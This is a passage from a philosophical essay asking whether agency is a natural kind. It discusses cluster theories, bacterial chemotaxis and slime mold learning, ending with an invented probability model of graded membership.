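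Mark Heller, in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats* (1996), extended the idea to free action. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. Opponents often object by imagining someone who meets a compatibilist definition of free action while a mad scientist secretly controls him. Heller pointed out that a compatibilist can accept such a counterexample without giving up compatibilism. The counterexample shows that the definition doesn't match the concept of free action, but the actions that people call free may not match that concept either.

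Deery added the cluster theory. He starts from behavior that seems to show the most sophisticated goal-directed agency people typically exercise, often in situations where others hold them responsible. On his view, people often act freely as long as they have enough of various features, related in the right ways to each other and to the world. He therefore holds that the default answer to "Do we have free will?" is yes.

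The Martian example raises a problem here too. If the Martians turned out to control everything people do, the clear cases of free action would all be cases of Martian control, so actions under Martian control would seem to be free. Deery, in *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, calls this the central obstacle to a natural-kind view of free choice and argues that his own view overcomes it. The cluster theory gives him a possible reply, since people whom Martians moved like puppets might not have the right features, or the features might not be related to the world in the right way.

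A similar objection applies to Sims. A cat that Martians steer by remote control might still be a cat, but it doesn't seem to be an agent. It seems more like a car, with the agent somewhere else. If that is right, "agent" isn't quite like "cat," because people already require an agent's behavior to come from the agent itself. Sims could reply that this is another intuition about an imaginary case, which research might overturn, but it is hard to imagine what research would persuade anyone that a remote-controlled cat is an agent.

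### From reference to existence

Suppose Sims is nevertheless right that "agent" refers directly. Then if the clear cases of agents belong to one natural kind, the word refers to that kind. But this doesn't show that they do. The prospectors' word referred to gold because gold and pyrite are different substances, whether or not anyone in the camp could tell them apart. Sims's reply about over-attribution likewise assumes a difference between the cases the mechanism gets right and those it gets wrong, and without a kind it isn't clear what that difference would be.

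McCormick points out, in discussing free will, that a word defined through clear examples can still fail to refer to anything, for instance if the examples turn out to have too little in common. She also reports Gregg Caruso's comparison of free will to phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things released. Even if they had introduced the word by pointing at a fire, it would have referred to nothing, because there was no such substance.

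In *Naturally free action*, Deery argues both that the concept of free will plausibly refers to many actual human behaviors and that these behaviors form a kind. In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on agency, Deery (2022) writes that reference succeeds if the clear cases "are held together in the right way," and that much of the work is explaining what the right way is. For agency, this means showing that the properties cluster and that something binds them.

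The evolutionary argument for the thesis is reasonable, but it supports less than the thesis needs. Natural selection is unlikely to have produced a mechanism for detecting agents unless there were agents to detect. But for the mechanism to be useful, the things it detected only had to share a few features that mattered to human ancestors, such as moving on their own and noticing who was nearby. Almost all of those things were people and other animals, so the concept might refer only to animals, or to animals with nervous systems. Human ancestors didn't need to spot bacteria, and the way infants recognize agents doesn't show whether a bacterium or a chess program is the same kind of thing as a dog.

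The word "agent" may also be ambiguous, as Shaun Nichols thinks "free will" is. On his view, "free will" refers in some conversations only to what fits a certain description, and in others to whatever the clear cases have in common. Which it refers to depends partly on people's practical interests. If "agent" works the same way, Davidson and a biologist could both be right about bacteria, because Davidson would be asking whether they fit a description and the biologist whether they resemble the clear cases. Sims's argument would then apply to only one use of the word.

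### How Buckner looked for a cluster

The missing step is to show that the properties go together. Cameron Buckner tried to do this for cognition in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015). He started from the practice of comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different animals and often have to decide whether an animal is thinking or merely reacting out of instinct or simple association. He collected eight abilities that they test for.

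| Ability | An experiment that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Responding to the same cue differently in different contexts | Vervet monkeys in the treetops run out of the tree when they hear a recorded eagle alarm, while those in bushes go deeper into cover |
| Learning new problems quickly | Harry Harlow's monkeys solved series after series of choice problems and got faster with each one |
| Sorting things into classes, and not only by how similar they look | Pigeons that have trained on many triangles respond much less to figures that aren't triangles, with a sharp drop instead of a gradual one |
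| Learning abstract relations | A chimpanzee named Sarah completed analogies, such as matching banana and banana peel with orange and orange peel |
| Combining information from different senses | Horses look longer when a call comes from a different horse than the one they just saw walk out of view |
| Holding back a learned response | Animals learn which of two options earns a reward, and then the experimenters switch them |
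| Ordering things along a scale | Animals learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then have to choose between B and D for the first time |
| Forming expectations | Rooks look longer at pictures of an object that floats in the air without support |

A process doesn't need all eight properties to count as cognitive, but one or two aren't enough. For instance, an animal that gets sick after a meal can learn very quickly to avoid the taste. Buckner doesn't count this as cognition, because the learning is limited to links between taste and nausea and the animal can't readily suppress the aversion.

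After listing the abilities, Buckner asks whether they cluster and admits that direct evidence is scarce. Most research groups specialize in one or two kinds of test, so few animals have taken many of them. A skeptic could argue that psychologists lump these abilities together only because behaviorists once had trouble explaining them. But some results are encouraging. Buckner cites a 2008 review by Louis Lefebvre and Daniel Sol, who found that tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and reversal learning are correlated across many species of birds and mammals. Abilities that compete for the same limited resources should often trade off, yet negative correlations seem to be rare. Buckner describes the evidence overall as vast and so far inconclusive.

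Buckner follows the version of the HPC theory that requires a shared mechanism, so correlations alone wouldn't be enough. One of the two possible mechanisms he discusses is the medial temporal lobes, a part of the mammalian brain that includes the hippocampus. Many brain regions can link one stimulus with another, but these seem to specialize in relations among several stimuli, such as their order or their arrangement in space. Damage to them impairs several of the abilities on Buckner's list. Birds have a hippocampus that descends from the same ancestral structure, and researchers have found similar patterns of connection in parts of the octopus and bee brains.

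The other possibility is a pattern of connections shared by many networks across the brain, perhaps one with more hubs to coordinate distant regions. In its favor, hippocampus size predicts only 11.5 percent of the variation in cognitive ability, far less than measures of the whole cortex do. But connectivity varies continuously, so it may not separate cognitive from noncognitive processes at any particular point. Buckner thinks the two proposals may be compatible, since the medial temporal lobes could help set up networks that later work without them.

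Buckner compares cognition to metal. Gold and lithium are different elements, but both are shiny and conduct electricity well because their outer electrons behave in similar ways. Mercury is liquid at room temperature, and the theory that explains why most metals are solid also explains this exception. Buckner suggests that octopuses and bees might be similar exceptions, atypical cases of cognition that the same theory explains. "Agent" could also be a broad category, like "metal", that includes quite different kinds of agent.

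A defender of the cluster view of agency can use Buckner's method but not many of his results. His evidence comes from animals, and every animal maintains itself. If everything in a sample has a property, that property can't be correlated with any other property in the sample. So even a perfect correlation among the eight abilities wouldn't show whether self-maintenance belongs in the same cluster.

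### Candidate properties of agency

Comparative psychologists gave Buckner a fairly standard set of tests to start from. No similar set exists for agency, but the literature suggests at least five properties.

Deery illustrates goal-directedness with an example from William James. Iron filings move toward a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo moves toward Juliet, and if someone builds a wall between them, he looks for a way around or over it. Both the filings and Romeo have an end state, but Romeo can reach his by many more routes.

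**Learning from outcomes.** This means changing what one does because of how it went before, as Harlow's monkeys did.

*Agency as a functional kind* treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency in both natural and artificial systems. A cluster theorist can accept that this kind of planning is important and treat it as one property among several.

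**Self-maintenance.** In an interview for Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell regards agency as the defining characteristic of living things, which "do work to keep themselves organized" and can act in the world. He distinguishes a cell's chemical upkeep from behavior, and prefers to use "agency" for behavior.

**Control of one's own behavior** is the ability to hold back or reverse a response that no longer works. Buckner describes a test for it that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990. A cat in a looking-glass world would find that its food bowl moves away when it approaches and comes closer when it retreats. If the cat approaches because it believes that this is how to get food, it should learn to back away. If approaching is just a fixed reaction to the bowl, the cat will keep doing it.

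Other lists are possible. Djedovic (2020), for example, in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, defines natural agency as the capacity to act in accordance with one's own norms. This capacity may well be important, but it is hard to test for separately from having goals and maintaining oneself. The table below applies the five properties to the seven test cases. The entries for the language model agent are provisional because the evidence on AI systems needs separate discussion.

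| Case | Goal-directedness | Learning from outcomes | Planning | Self-maintenance | Control of its own behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Weak: one response | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Slight |
| Slime mold | Yes | Limited | No clear evidence | Yes | Limited |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | In some programs, during training | Yes, within the game | No | Within the game |
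| Language model agent | Yes, on many tasks | During training, and to some extent within a task | Yes, on many tasks | No | Partial |

Two of the properties in this table are little help in predicting the others, although the table looks at first like a cluster, with the human and the dog at one end and the thermostat at the other. Goal-directedness appears in every row, at least weakly, so here it can't help predict anything else. Self-maintenance separates the organisms from the machines but is a poor guide to the other properties, such as planning, which the chess program does and the bacterium doesn't.

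The remaining three, learning, planning and control, do tend to occur together, which is the best support in the table for the clustering claim. But even this evidence is thin. Some of the correlation comes from the tests, since an animal that does well when experimenters switch the rewarded option has both learned something new and held back an old response. And the seven cases are on the list because people argue about them, so they aren't a fair sample.

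A better test would check many more systems for all five properties, including some that people rarely think of as agents. An ant colony would be a good example. According to *A phylogeny of agents*, a biologist might see a colony as something that learns from experience, responds strategically to threats and keeps itself in balance. If the cluster view is right, colonies should also be better than chance at planning and at dropping habits that have stopped working. Researchers could test this by moving a colony's food.

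## What could hold the properties of agency together in living things?

Even if ant colonies did as well on such tests as the cluster view predicts, this would support only the clustering claim. The binding claim also requires that something cause the properties to cluster. In living things there are at least four candidate causes, and each would hold together a different part of the cluster.

| Candidate | Properties it could tie together | What would show that it does |
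|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Goal-directedness and control of behavior, because an organism that has to keep itself alive has needs and must act to meet them | Changing what an organism can use changes what it pursues |
| Natural selection for organisms that move around | All five, because movement makes sensing, learning and planning more useful | Lineages tend to gain these properties together when they become mobile, and lose them together when they settle |
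| Learning | Learning from outcomes, planning and control of behavior | Blocking an animal's learning also impairs its planning and control |
| Control by larger structures inside the organism over smaller ones | Goal-directedness and control of behavior | Disrupting the larger structure disorganizes behavior although the small parts still work |

### How a bacterium finds food

Philosophers often illustrate these ideas with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and biologists know in detail how it finds food. The cell has six to eight flagella, rigid filaments that it turns like corkscrews. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run." When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles," which leaves it pointing in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that a run lasts about a second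 on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. Without a chemical to follow, the cell wanders at random.

Some larger cells find the source of a chemical by comparing its concentration on their two sides. *E. coli* instead compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago. *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism of Peritrichously Flagellated Chemotactic Bacteria* describes this as probably the better method for a cell of *E. coli*'s size and speed.

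*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the short chain of proteins that makes the comparison. Receptors on the cell's surface regulate an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it passes a phosphate group to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motor of a flagellum and makes it turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell keeps running. Other enzymes then adjust chemical tags on the receptors until the receptors return to their earlier state, so the cell can respond to the next change however high the concentration has become. As a result, runs that happen to lead toward the food last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts toward the food without choosing a direction.

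This process makes the bacterium goal-directed, because the cell reaches food from many starting points and recovers when something knocks it off course. The process doesn't let the cell plan. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency*, the cell has no access to its own movements through space, only to a rising or falling concentration. The cell also can't learn from outcomes, because the tags on its receptors briefly record how much of the chemical was present, but not whether swimming toward it did the cell any good. For the same reason, the cell has only slight control over its behavior. It can delay a tumble, but nothing in this chain of proteins would make it stop pursuing a chemical that turned out to be useless as food.

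### Does staying alive set the goal?

On the organizational account of agency, an organism's goals come from keeping itself in existence. In a leading version, published in 2015, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio hold that the parts of an organism show "closure of constraints." A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the material for the membrane. Closure means that the constraints depend on one another in this way and together maintain the whole. As Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, agency on this account is the work of the constraints that regulate the organism's interactions with its surroundings. The flagellum is one of these constraints, since it moves the cell toward the nutrients that keep the network of constraints going.

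Barandiaran and colleagues reach a similar view by requiring individuality, activity and norms, and they test these conditions on several cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors aren't governed by any norm of hers. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's needs are met, but the cat is acting, not the kitten. A bacterium that swims toward food it needs meets all three conditions.

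It is difficult to say what makes something the active source of its behavior. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with the air and with gravity in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore appeal to control over the conditions of the interaction. They let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, which affect each other under a set of conditions Q:

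dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

The agent and the environment play the same role in these equations. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for certain stretches of time. It describes how the agent's state changes p, some of the conditions in Q. The diver's jump changes the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely. The environment doesn't typically change the conditions this way, although it can by accident.

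The three conditions are meant as a definition, each necessary and together sufficient, so this is not a cluster theory. But a cluster theorist can borrow the causal explanation behind it. A living cell is always breaking down and rebuilding itself, so some circumstances are good for it and others are bad, which gives it norms. It also needs energy and materials from outside, so it eventually has to act to get them. Metabolism is the main example of such a self-sustaining network, but patterns of brain activity and social habits could form others. A machine without a metabolism would therefore be excluded only if it had no other self-sustaining network.

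If this account is right, what a bacterium pursues should depend on what its metabolism can use, but in 1969 Julius Adler found strong evidence that this isn't so in *E. coli*. The cells swam toward some chemicals that they couldn't metabolize and ignored others that they metabolized extensively. Some mutants could still use a chemical but no longer swam toward it. Biologists came to accept that metabolism builds the swimming machinery but doesn't control where the cells swim.

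Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review later findings that complicate this picture. *E. coli* moves toward oxygen only if it can use the oxygen, and other researchers saw it swim toward glycerol, which Adler had listed among the foods it ignores. The evidence is clearer for *Azospirillum brasilense*, which stops swimming toward an attractive chemical if researchers block its metabolism of that chemical, but still swims toward others. Egbert and his co-authors also simulated a bacterium with no sensors. Its chance of tumbling rose with the amount of a substance its metabolism produced, so it stayed where its metabolism was running well and moved on when it wasn't. The simulation shows that metabolism alone could steer a cell, but they did not try to establish how likely real bacteria are to work this way.

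The result for *Azospirillum* is the most useful of these findings because it separates metabolism's role in directing behaviour from its role in supplying energy. Shutting down an organism's whole metabolism stops it learning and pursuing goals, but only because this kills the organism. A thermostat also stops working without electricity, but the electricity supply doesn't explain why it keeps a room at 20 degrees. Blocking the use of one chemical removes one goal and leaves the rest of the cell working, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the binding claim.

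The account has more trouble with goals that survival doesn't require. In Fulda's example, an animal that tries to eat an insect and fails has missed a goal, but it doesn't die. Mating is a harder case, since many animals risk their lives for it. Self-maintenance may explain why organisms have goals at all without explaining most of the goals they have.

### Constitution and behavior

Fulda contrasts accounts that define agency by how a system is constituted, such as the organizational account, with accounts that define it by how a system behaves. His main example of the second kind is Denis Walsh's ecological account. On Walsh's view, an agent has a repertoire of possible responses and draws on it to pursue its goals, according to what its surroundings offer or prevent. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for example, would turn left if the gazelle jumped left and right if it jumped right. An amoeba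 that hunts smaller cells shows a similar pattern, although it has no legs, eyes or brain.

According to Fulda, the organizational account places agency among physical causes, but it treats "the bacterium swam that way in order to reach glucose" as just another statement about causes. He thinks this leaves out what the bacterium would have done if the glucose had been elsewhere. In his view, the ecological account captures that pattern but doesn't explain what produces it.

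He proposes to combine them in two stages. Biologists would first identify agents by their behavior and then look for the internal organization that produces it. He compares agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, yet physicists can describe how each flows without mentioning the molecules. Closure of constraints would then be one kind of internal organization that produces agents, and there might be others.

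This brings Fulda close to Slater's position that a kind needs a stable pattern but no particular mechanism. But the comparison with fluids is incomplete. Physicists can often explain why molecular details make so little difference to how a fluid flows, while Fulda doesn't explain why bodies as different as an amoeba's and a cheetah's should produce the same pattern of pursuit. Natural selection is the obvious explanation, but he sets it aside as a separate topic.

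### Selection for organisms that move

Cheetahs and amoebas pursue prey because the ancestors that caught more of it tended to leave more offspring. James DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that goal-directedness is "something that evolved by natural selection," and he opposes describing it as agency. A cluster theorist can accept his evolutionary explanation and still hold that the properties of agency mark out a kind, because Boyd included shared selection pressures among the causes that hold a species together.

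Natural selection in general is too broad to explain why the properties of agency occur together, since it also produced traits unrelated to agency, such as tree bark. Selection for organisms that move around is a more promising explanation. Senses are more useful to an animal that can approach or flee from what it detects. An animal that travels also meets more varied situations, which makes learning more useful, and can choose between routes, which makes planning more useful. On this account, each property increases the advantage of having the others.

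The evidence from bacteria supports only the first part of this explanation. Bacteria that can follow chemicals grow considerably better than others where nutrients are unevenly spread, and *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism* cites models in which this ability matters as much as growth rate in competition. However, *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* (Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues, 2016) describes the ecological conditions that favor this ability as largely unknown.

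*E. coli* also navigates far less well than physics allows. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much useful information a cell could get from the molecules that reach its sensors, then measured how much single cells encode. The cells encoded about a hundredth of the maximum. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) describes simulations in which an ideal cell with all the available information climbed a gradient a few times faster. Yet real cells climb almost as fast as anything could with so little information, according to *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021). Selection seems to have favored cells that find food within the limits of the machinery they already had.

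None of this shows that selection for movement ties navigation to learning or planning. A better test would compare many related lineages, some mobile and some not. Sea squirts are suggestive because the larva swims and has a simple brain, but breaks down much of its nervous system after attaching permanently to a rock. Selection for movement would be a strong candidate for holding these properties together if learning and control of behavior also tended to decline in lineages that gave up moving, but not if they came and went independently of movement.

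### Learning without neurons

An animal that learns which actions lead to which outcomes can use that knowledge to plan and to drop a habit when its outcome changes. This could explain why planning and control tend to accompany learning. The closest thing to a direct test is Buckner's evidence that damage to the medial temporal lobes impairs several such abilities at once.

Learning could play this role outside the animals only if something without neurons can learn. Researchers dispute whether bacteria can. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, note that in most of the relevant experiments the bacteria changed by evolving over many generations, not by learning within one lifetime.

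They looked for learning in the slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with many nuclei. Once a day, each of 410 slime molds had to cross a short bridge of gel to reach food. For the first five days, 140 crossed bridges containing quinine, 70 crossed bridges containing caffeine, and 200 crossed plain bridges. Slime molds avoid quinine and caffeine, but the doses were too low to harm them.

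On the first day, the slime molds with plain bridges took about an hour to move onto the bridge and another hour to cross it. Those that met quinine held back for two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, stretching out only a narrow strand. Those that met caffeine held back for almost five hours but crossed at normal speed. Over the next few days both groups hesitated less and less, and the quinine group eventually crossed twice as fast as on the first day.

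On the sixth day, to rule out tiredness or dulled senses as the cause of these results, the experimenters gave some of the slime molds the substance they hadn't met before. Slime molds used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as slime molds new to both substances did, and those used to caffeine likewise avoided quinine. All the slime molds then crossed plain bridges for two days. On the ninth day, the quinine group avoided quinine as it had at the start, while the caffeine group had regained only part of its aversion to caffeine.

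This is habituation, in which an organism learns to ignore a repeated stimulus that doesn't matter. Another team later found the same effect with quinine after four days of training, as *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* describes. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) studied how slime molds retain what they learn. The memory may be partly chemical. According to CNRS's *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, slime molds habituated to salt stored the salt they had absorbed and stayed habituated through up to a month of dormancy.

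The experiment is good evidence that learning doesn't require neurons, but it doesn't show that slime molds learn from outcomes. A slime mold could react less to quinine without connecting crossing the bridge with finding food. Experiments on *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, come closer to showing that kind of learning. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* mentions some in which *Paramecium* was trained with electric shocks to tell light from dark.

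Even if many single cells turn out to learn, learning can't be what ties goal-directedness to self-maintenance, because *E. coli* apparently has both without it. At most, learning holds together the upper part of the cluster, which includes planning and control.

### Larger structures in control

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, begin by explaining goal-directedness as guidance from outside. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile keeps its course over stones and through grass because polarized light from the sky guides it. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, they could no longer find their way. Babcock and McShea call a larger structure that guides something within it a field. By this standard, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, since a gravitational field guides it to the bottom.

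The rock is not an agent, because agency requires that the field and the thing it guides both be inside the system. A rip current that carries a swimmer away from the shore is outside her, but if she swims out to get away from noisy children, her own wish for quiet moves her. Babcock and McShea suggest that such a wish may be a large pattern of brain activity that directs a smaller motor center, which in turn directs her muscles.

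On Babcock and McShea's view, an *E. coli* cell following a food gradient has less agency than one swimming aimlessly where there is no food, because the gradient partly controls its movement. The aimless cell is fully an agent even though it starves. They accept this odd consequence, and add that organisms do best when they give up some agency to be guided by their surroundings. They expect that Moreno and Mossio would disagree, since aimless swimming does nothing to maintain the cell.

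This makes internal control a poor candidate for tying agency to the pursuit of goals, because in their own example one falls as the other rises. A defender could reply that the same internal structures let the cell follow a gradient when one is present, so the two capacities still occur together. Hurricanes are a more serious problem. Babcock and McShea count a hurricane as having some agency because its rotation directs the eye and the surrounding wall of cloud. But hurricanes don't learn or plan, so internal control evidently doesn't guarantee the rest of the cluster.

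It is also unclear whether control in *E. coli* runs from large to small. CheY is a single small protein, and it reverses the motor of a flagellum far bigger than itself. Babcock and McShea could answer that the concentration of CheY across the whole cell is the relevant field, much as they treat the chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo as fields. That is reasonable, but it makes fields easy to find, which makes the theory harder to test.

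Slime molds offer better evidence. Their bodies are networks of tubes, and as they habituated to quinine, the networks changed from a tree shape to a mesh. When the experimenters disrupted or redirected the networks after training, the learned behavior changed. If the absorbed quinine were the whole memory, rearranging the tubes should have made no difference. The large-scale structure therefore seems to matter to what the organism has learned.

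### One mechanism or several?

The slime mold result suggests that learning and control by larger structures may not be separate candidates. Watson (2023) argues that a whole can have more agency than its parts put together when experience changes the relations among the parts. If so, learning is one way a larger structure gains control over smaller ones.

The other two are harder to merge. Self-maintenance goes on inside one organism from moment to moment, while selection acts on populations over generations, and each can occur without the other's usual effects. A honeybee worker, for example, normally leaves no offspring, and if she stings a mammal to defend the hive, she usually dies. Her behavior is clearly goal-directed, but the goal doesn't serve her own survival. Selection can explain it, because the relatives she protects carry many of the same genes. On the organizational account,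 the self-maintaining system may have to be the colony. Babcock and McShea suggest that for many purposes an ant colony is the agent and a single ant is mainly a part of it.

Agency could have several binding mechanisms, as species do on Boyd's account, provided they work together on the same organisms. There is a plausible account of how they might do so in animals. An organism has needs it must meet to stay alive. Selection favors organisms that move to meet those needs, and movement makes it worth learning what leads to what. As bodies grow larger, coordinating all this takes structures that control many parts at once. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a similar path from self-maintaining protocells, the simplest precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. The order is plausible, but most of the evidence concerns single steps, and the links between them are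 largely untested.

Plants and viruses seem at first to count against the cluster claim. Plants maintain themselves and respond flexibly to light but show little sign of planning. Natural selection acts on viruses as strongly as on anything else, but a virus outside a cell does almost nothing. Ball (2023) reports the view that viruses lack the autonomy that genuine agency requires (*Organisms as Agents of Evolution*).

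Boyd's definition allows for such cases because it requires only that the properties often occur together. But if every exception were acceptable, nothing could count against the theory. The exceptions help a cluster theorist only if the proposed mechanisms explain them, as the theory of metals explains why mercury is liquid. The mechanisms proposed for agency explain them fairly well. Plants mostly stay where they are, so we wouldn't expect selection for movement to give them planning. Viruses have no metabolism of their own, so on the organizational account they have no needs to act on. The bee has all five properties, so she is a problem for one explanation of the cluster but not for the cluster itself.

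The exceptions are worrying mainly because there are so many. Most organisms are microbes, and most of the living matter on Earth is plants. Only animals, and perhaps not all of them, clearly have the whole set of properties. The thesis needs a single cluster, but there may be two. The first is self-maintenance with simple goal-directedness, which almost all living things have. The second is learning, planning and control, which evolved later in organisms that already had the first. Boyd's theory could treat these as a single kind if having the older properties made the newer ones more likely. But after more than three billion years, nearly all lineages with the older properties still show no sign of planning.

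## How can membership come in degrees while generalizations stay reliable?

If agency comes in degrees, a bacterium could count as an agent to a low degree, since it pursues food and keeps itself alive but doesn't plan. But "degree" can mean several things, and people who don't separate them can mistake their own uncertainty about whether a bacterium is an agent for a low degree of agency in the bacterium.

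### What "more of an agent" can mean

Degree of membership sometimes means how many of the cluster's properties a system has, and sometimes how strongly it has each one. For example, people can plan much further ahead than dogs. A chess program can rank high on one measure and low on the other, since it plans further ahead than any human within the game but has fewer of the properties than a dog.

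Degree of membership can also mean how fully the binding mechanism operates. If Buckner is right about the medial temporal lobes, an animal with slight damage to them may have a weakened mechanism behind several of its abilities. By contrast, a wolf that has lost a leg lacks one typical property of wolves, but whatever makes wolves alike may work as well in it as in its packmates.

Finally, people use degrees to express confidence, which is different from degree of membership. A biologist who sees a speck move in a drop of water may be 60 percent sure that it is alive.

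None of these is the same as typicality. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, though both are fully birds. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded from such cases that judgments of typicality and membership reflect different psychological processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that both could depend on similarity to a prototype. As similarity increases, typicality keeps rising, while judged membership climbs from zero to one and stays there. People's judgments about 482 items in 17 categories fit this pattern well. But Hampton is explaining how people classify things, and a prototype can be a poor guide to a natural kind. *Why people are atypical agents* argues that the prototype of an agent should be something simple and governed by feedback, such as an insect, instead of an adult human. Adopting that proposal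 would make humans less typical agents even though nothing about them had changed.

Membership is indeterminate, rather than a matter of degree, when there is no fact about whether something is an agent. This might be true of a slime mold even if biologists knew everything about its properties and mechanisms.

It can also be indeterminate whether a group of things forms a kind at all. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, finds three reasons for this in Boyd's theory. The theory requires a "large" number of shared properties, and "large" is vague. It also doesn't settle how finely to describe the properties or how finely to divide up the mechanisms. Taylor's example is a dispute about concepts, the mental representations that people combine into thoughts. Daniel Weiskopf thinks concepts are a natural kind, partly because they can all combine, as "wooden"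 and "spoon" do. Edouard Machery replies that different types of concept play different roles when they combine. They agree that concepts combine but disagree about how much detail matters, and Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts are a natural kind.

The same could happen with agency. A dog and a slime mold both find new routes when something blocks the old one, but a more detailed description would mention the dog's brain and the slime mold's network of tubes. If there is no correct choice between the two descriptions, there may be no fact about whether agents are a natural kind, even if everyone agrees about each organism.

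### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a cluster can support good predictions although no property is necessary. Suppose that 30 percent of systems contain a certain mechanism. A system with the mechanism has each of four properties, A, B, C and D, with probability 0.9, and a system without it has each with probability 0.1. Once we know whether a system has the mechanism, the properties are independent, so learning that it has A doesn't change the probability that it has B.

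If we know nothing about a system, the probability that it has D is the base rate:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

Now suppose we find that a system has A and B but lacks C. There are two ways this could happen:

- With the mechanism: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0243
- Without the mechanism: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0063

The probability that the mechanism is present is therefore 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0063), or about 0.794. To predict D, we weight the two possibilities accordingly:

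0.794 × 0.9 + 0.206 × 0.1 = 0.74

The same steps give the other results.

| How many of A, B and C the system has | Probability that it has the mechanism | Probability that it has D |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| None | Less than 0.001 | 0.10 |

If each of the four properties occurs independently in 90 percent of the systems with the mechanism, about a third of those systems lack at least one property, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Someone who finds three of the properties in one of these systems can still predict the fourth with 90 percent reliability, so the generalization remains useful despite the exceptions.

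In this example every system either has the mechanism or doesn't, so if having it is what makes something a member, membership is all or nothing. The table's figure of 0.79 for a system that has A and B but lacks C measures our confidence that it is a member, not its degree of membership. In the same way, a patient with a 79 percent chance of a broken wrist doesn't have 79 percent of a fracture. Imperfect clustering is therefore not evidence for the grading claim, because a kind with a sharp boundary can produce it too.

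The calculation also depends on the 10 percent rate among systems without the mechanism. If something copied the properties into such systems, finding three properties would be much weaker evidence.

### When the mechanism comes in degrees

We can represent graded membership by giving the mechanism a strength m between 0 and 1 and setting the probability of each property to 0.1 + 0.8m. The probability is 0.1 when m is 0 and 0.9 when m is 1, as before, and it is 0.5 when m is one half. The properties are again independent once we know m.

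| | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any one property | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of at least two of the four | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.996 |
| Probability of all four | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

A half-strength member has a 50 percent chance of having property D, so the model is little help in predicting whether a particular one has it. But a researcher looking for systems with D would find them five times as often among half-strength members as among systems without the mechanism. Predicting that a system has at least two of the properties would be right 69 percent of the time for half-strength members, compared with 5 percent for systems without the mechanism. Predictions get gradually worse as the mechanism weakens.

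In the model, a weaker member can have more of the properties than a stronger one. About one half-strength member in 16 has all four, while about one full-strength member in 20 has exactly two. The number of properties is useful evidence of mechanism strength but not a measure of it. If the three strengths in the table were equally common, a system with exactly two properties would have about a four-in-five chance of being a half-strength member.

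Even if no fact settles whether half-strength systems belong to the kind, generalizations can stay reliable when few systems are at half strength. If 30 percent of systems are at full strength, 5 percent at half strength and 65 percent at zero, then 90 percent of the full-strength systems have property A. Counting the half-strength systems as members lowers the figure only to 84 percent. Either way, members usually have A and nonmembers usually don't. Whewell's two forests are likewise distinct because few trees grow on the plain between them.

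The generalization is less secure if strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a membership cutoff of 0.3, 62 percent of members have A, but with a cutoff of 0.7, 78 percent do. The result then depends partly on where we choose to put the cutoff, which reflects Serpico and Guala's worry that theorists have to decide where a cluster ends. Researchers could avoid that choice by predicting directly from m, but then agency might be a quantity instead of a kind. Khalidi distinguishes natural kinds from natural properties such as mass, which vary along a spectrum and typically have few effects unless they combine with other properties. On that view, an evenly spread m could still mark a natural kind if many other properties depended on it, but the kind would be unusual.

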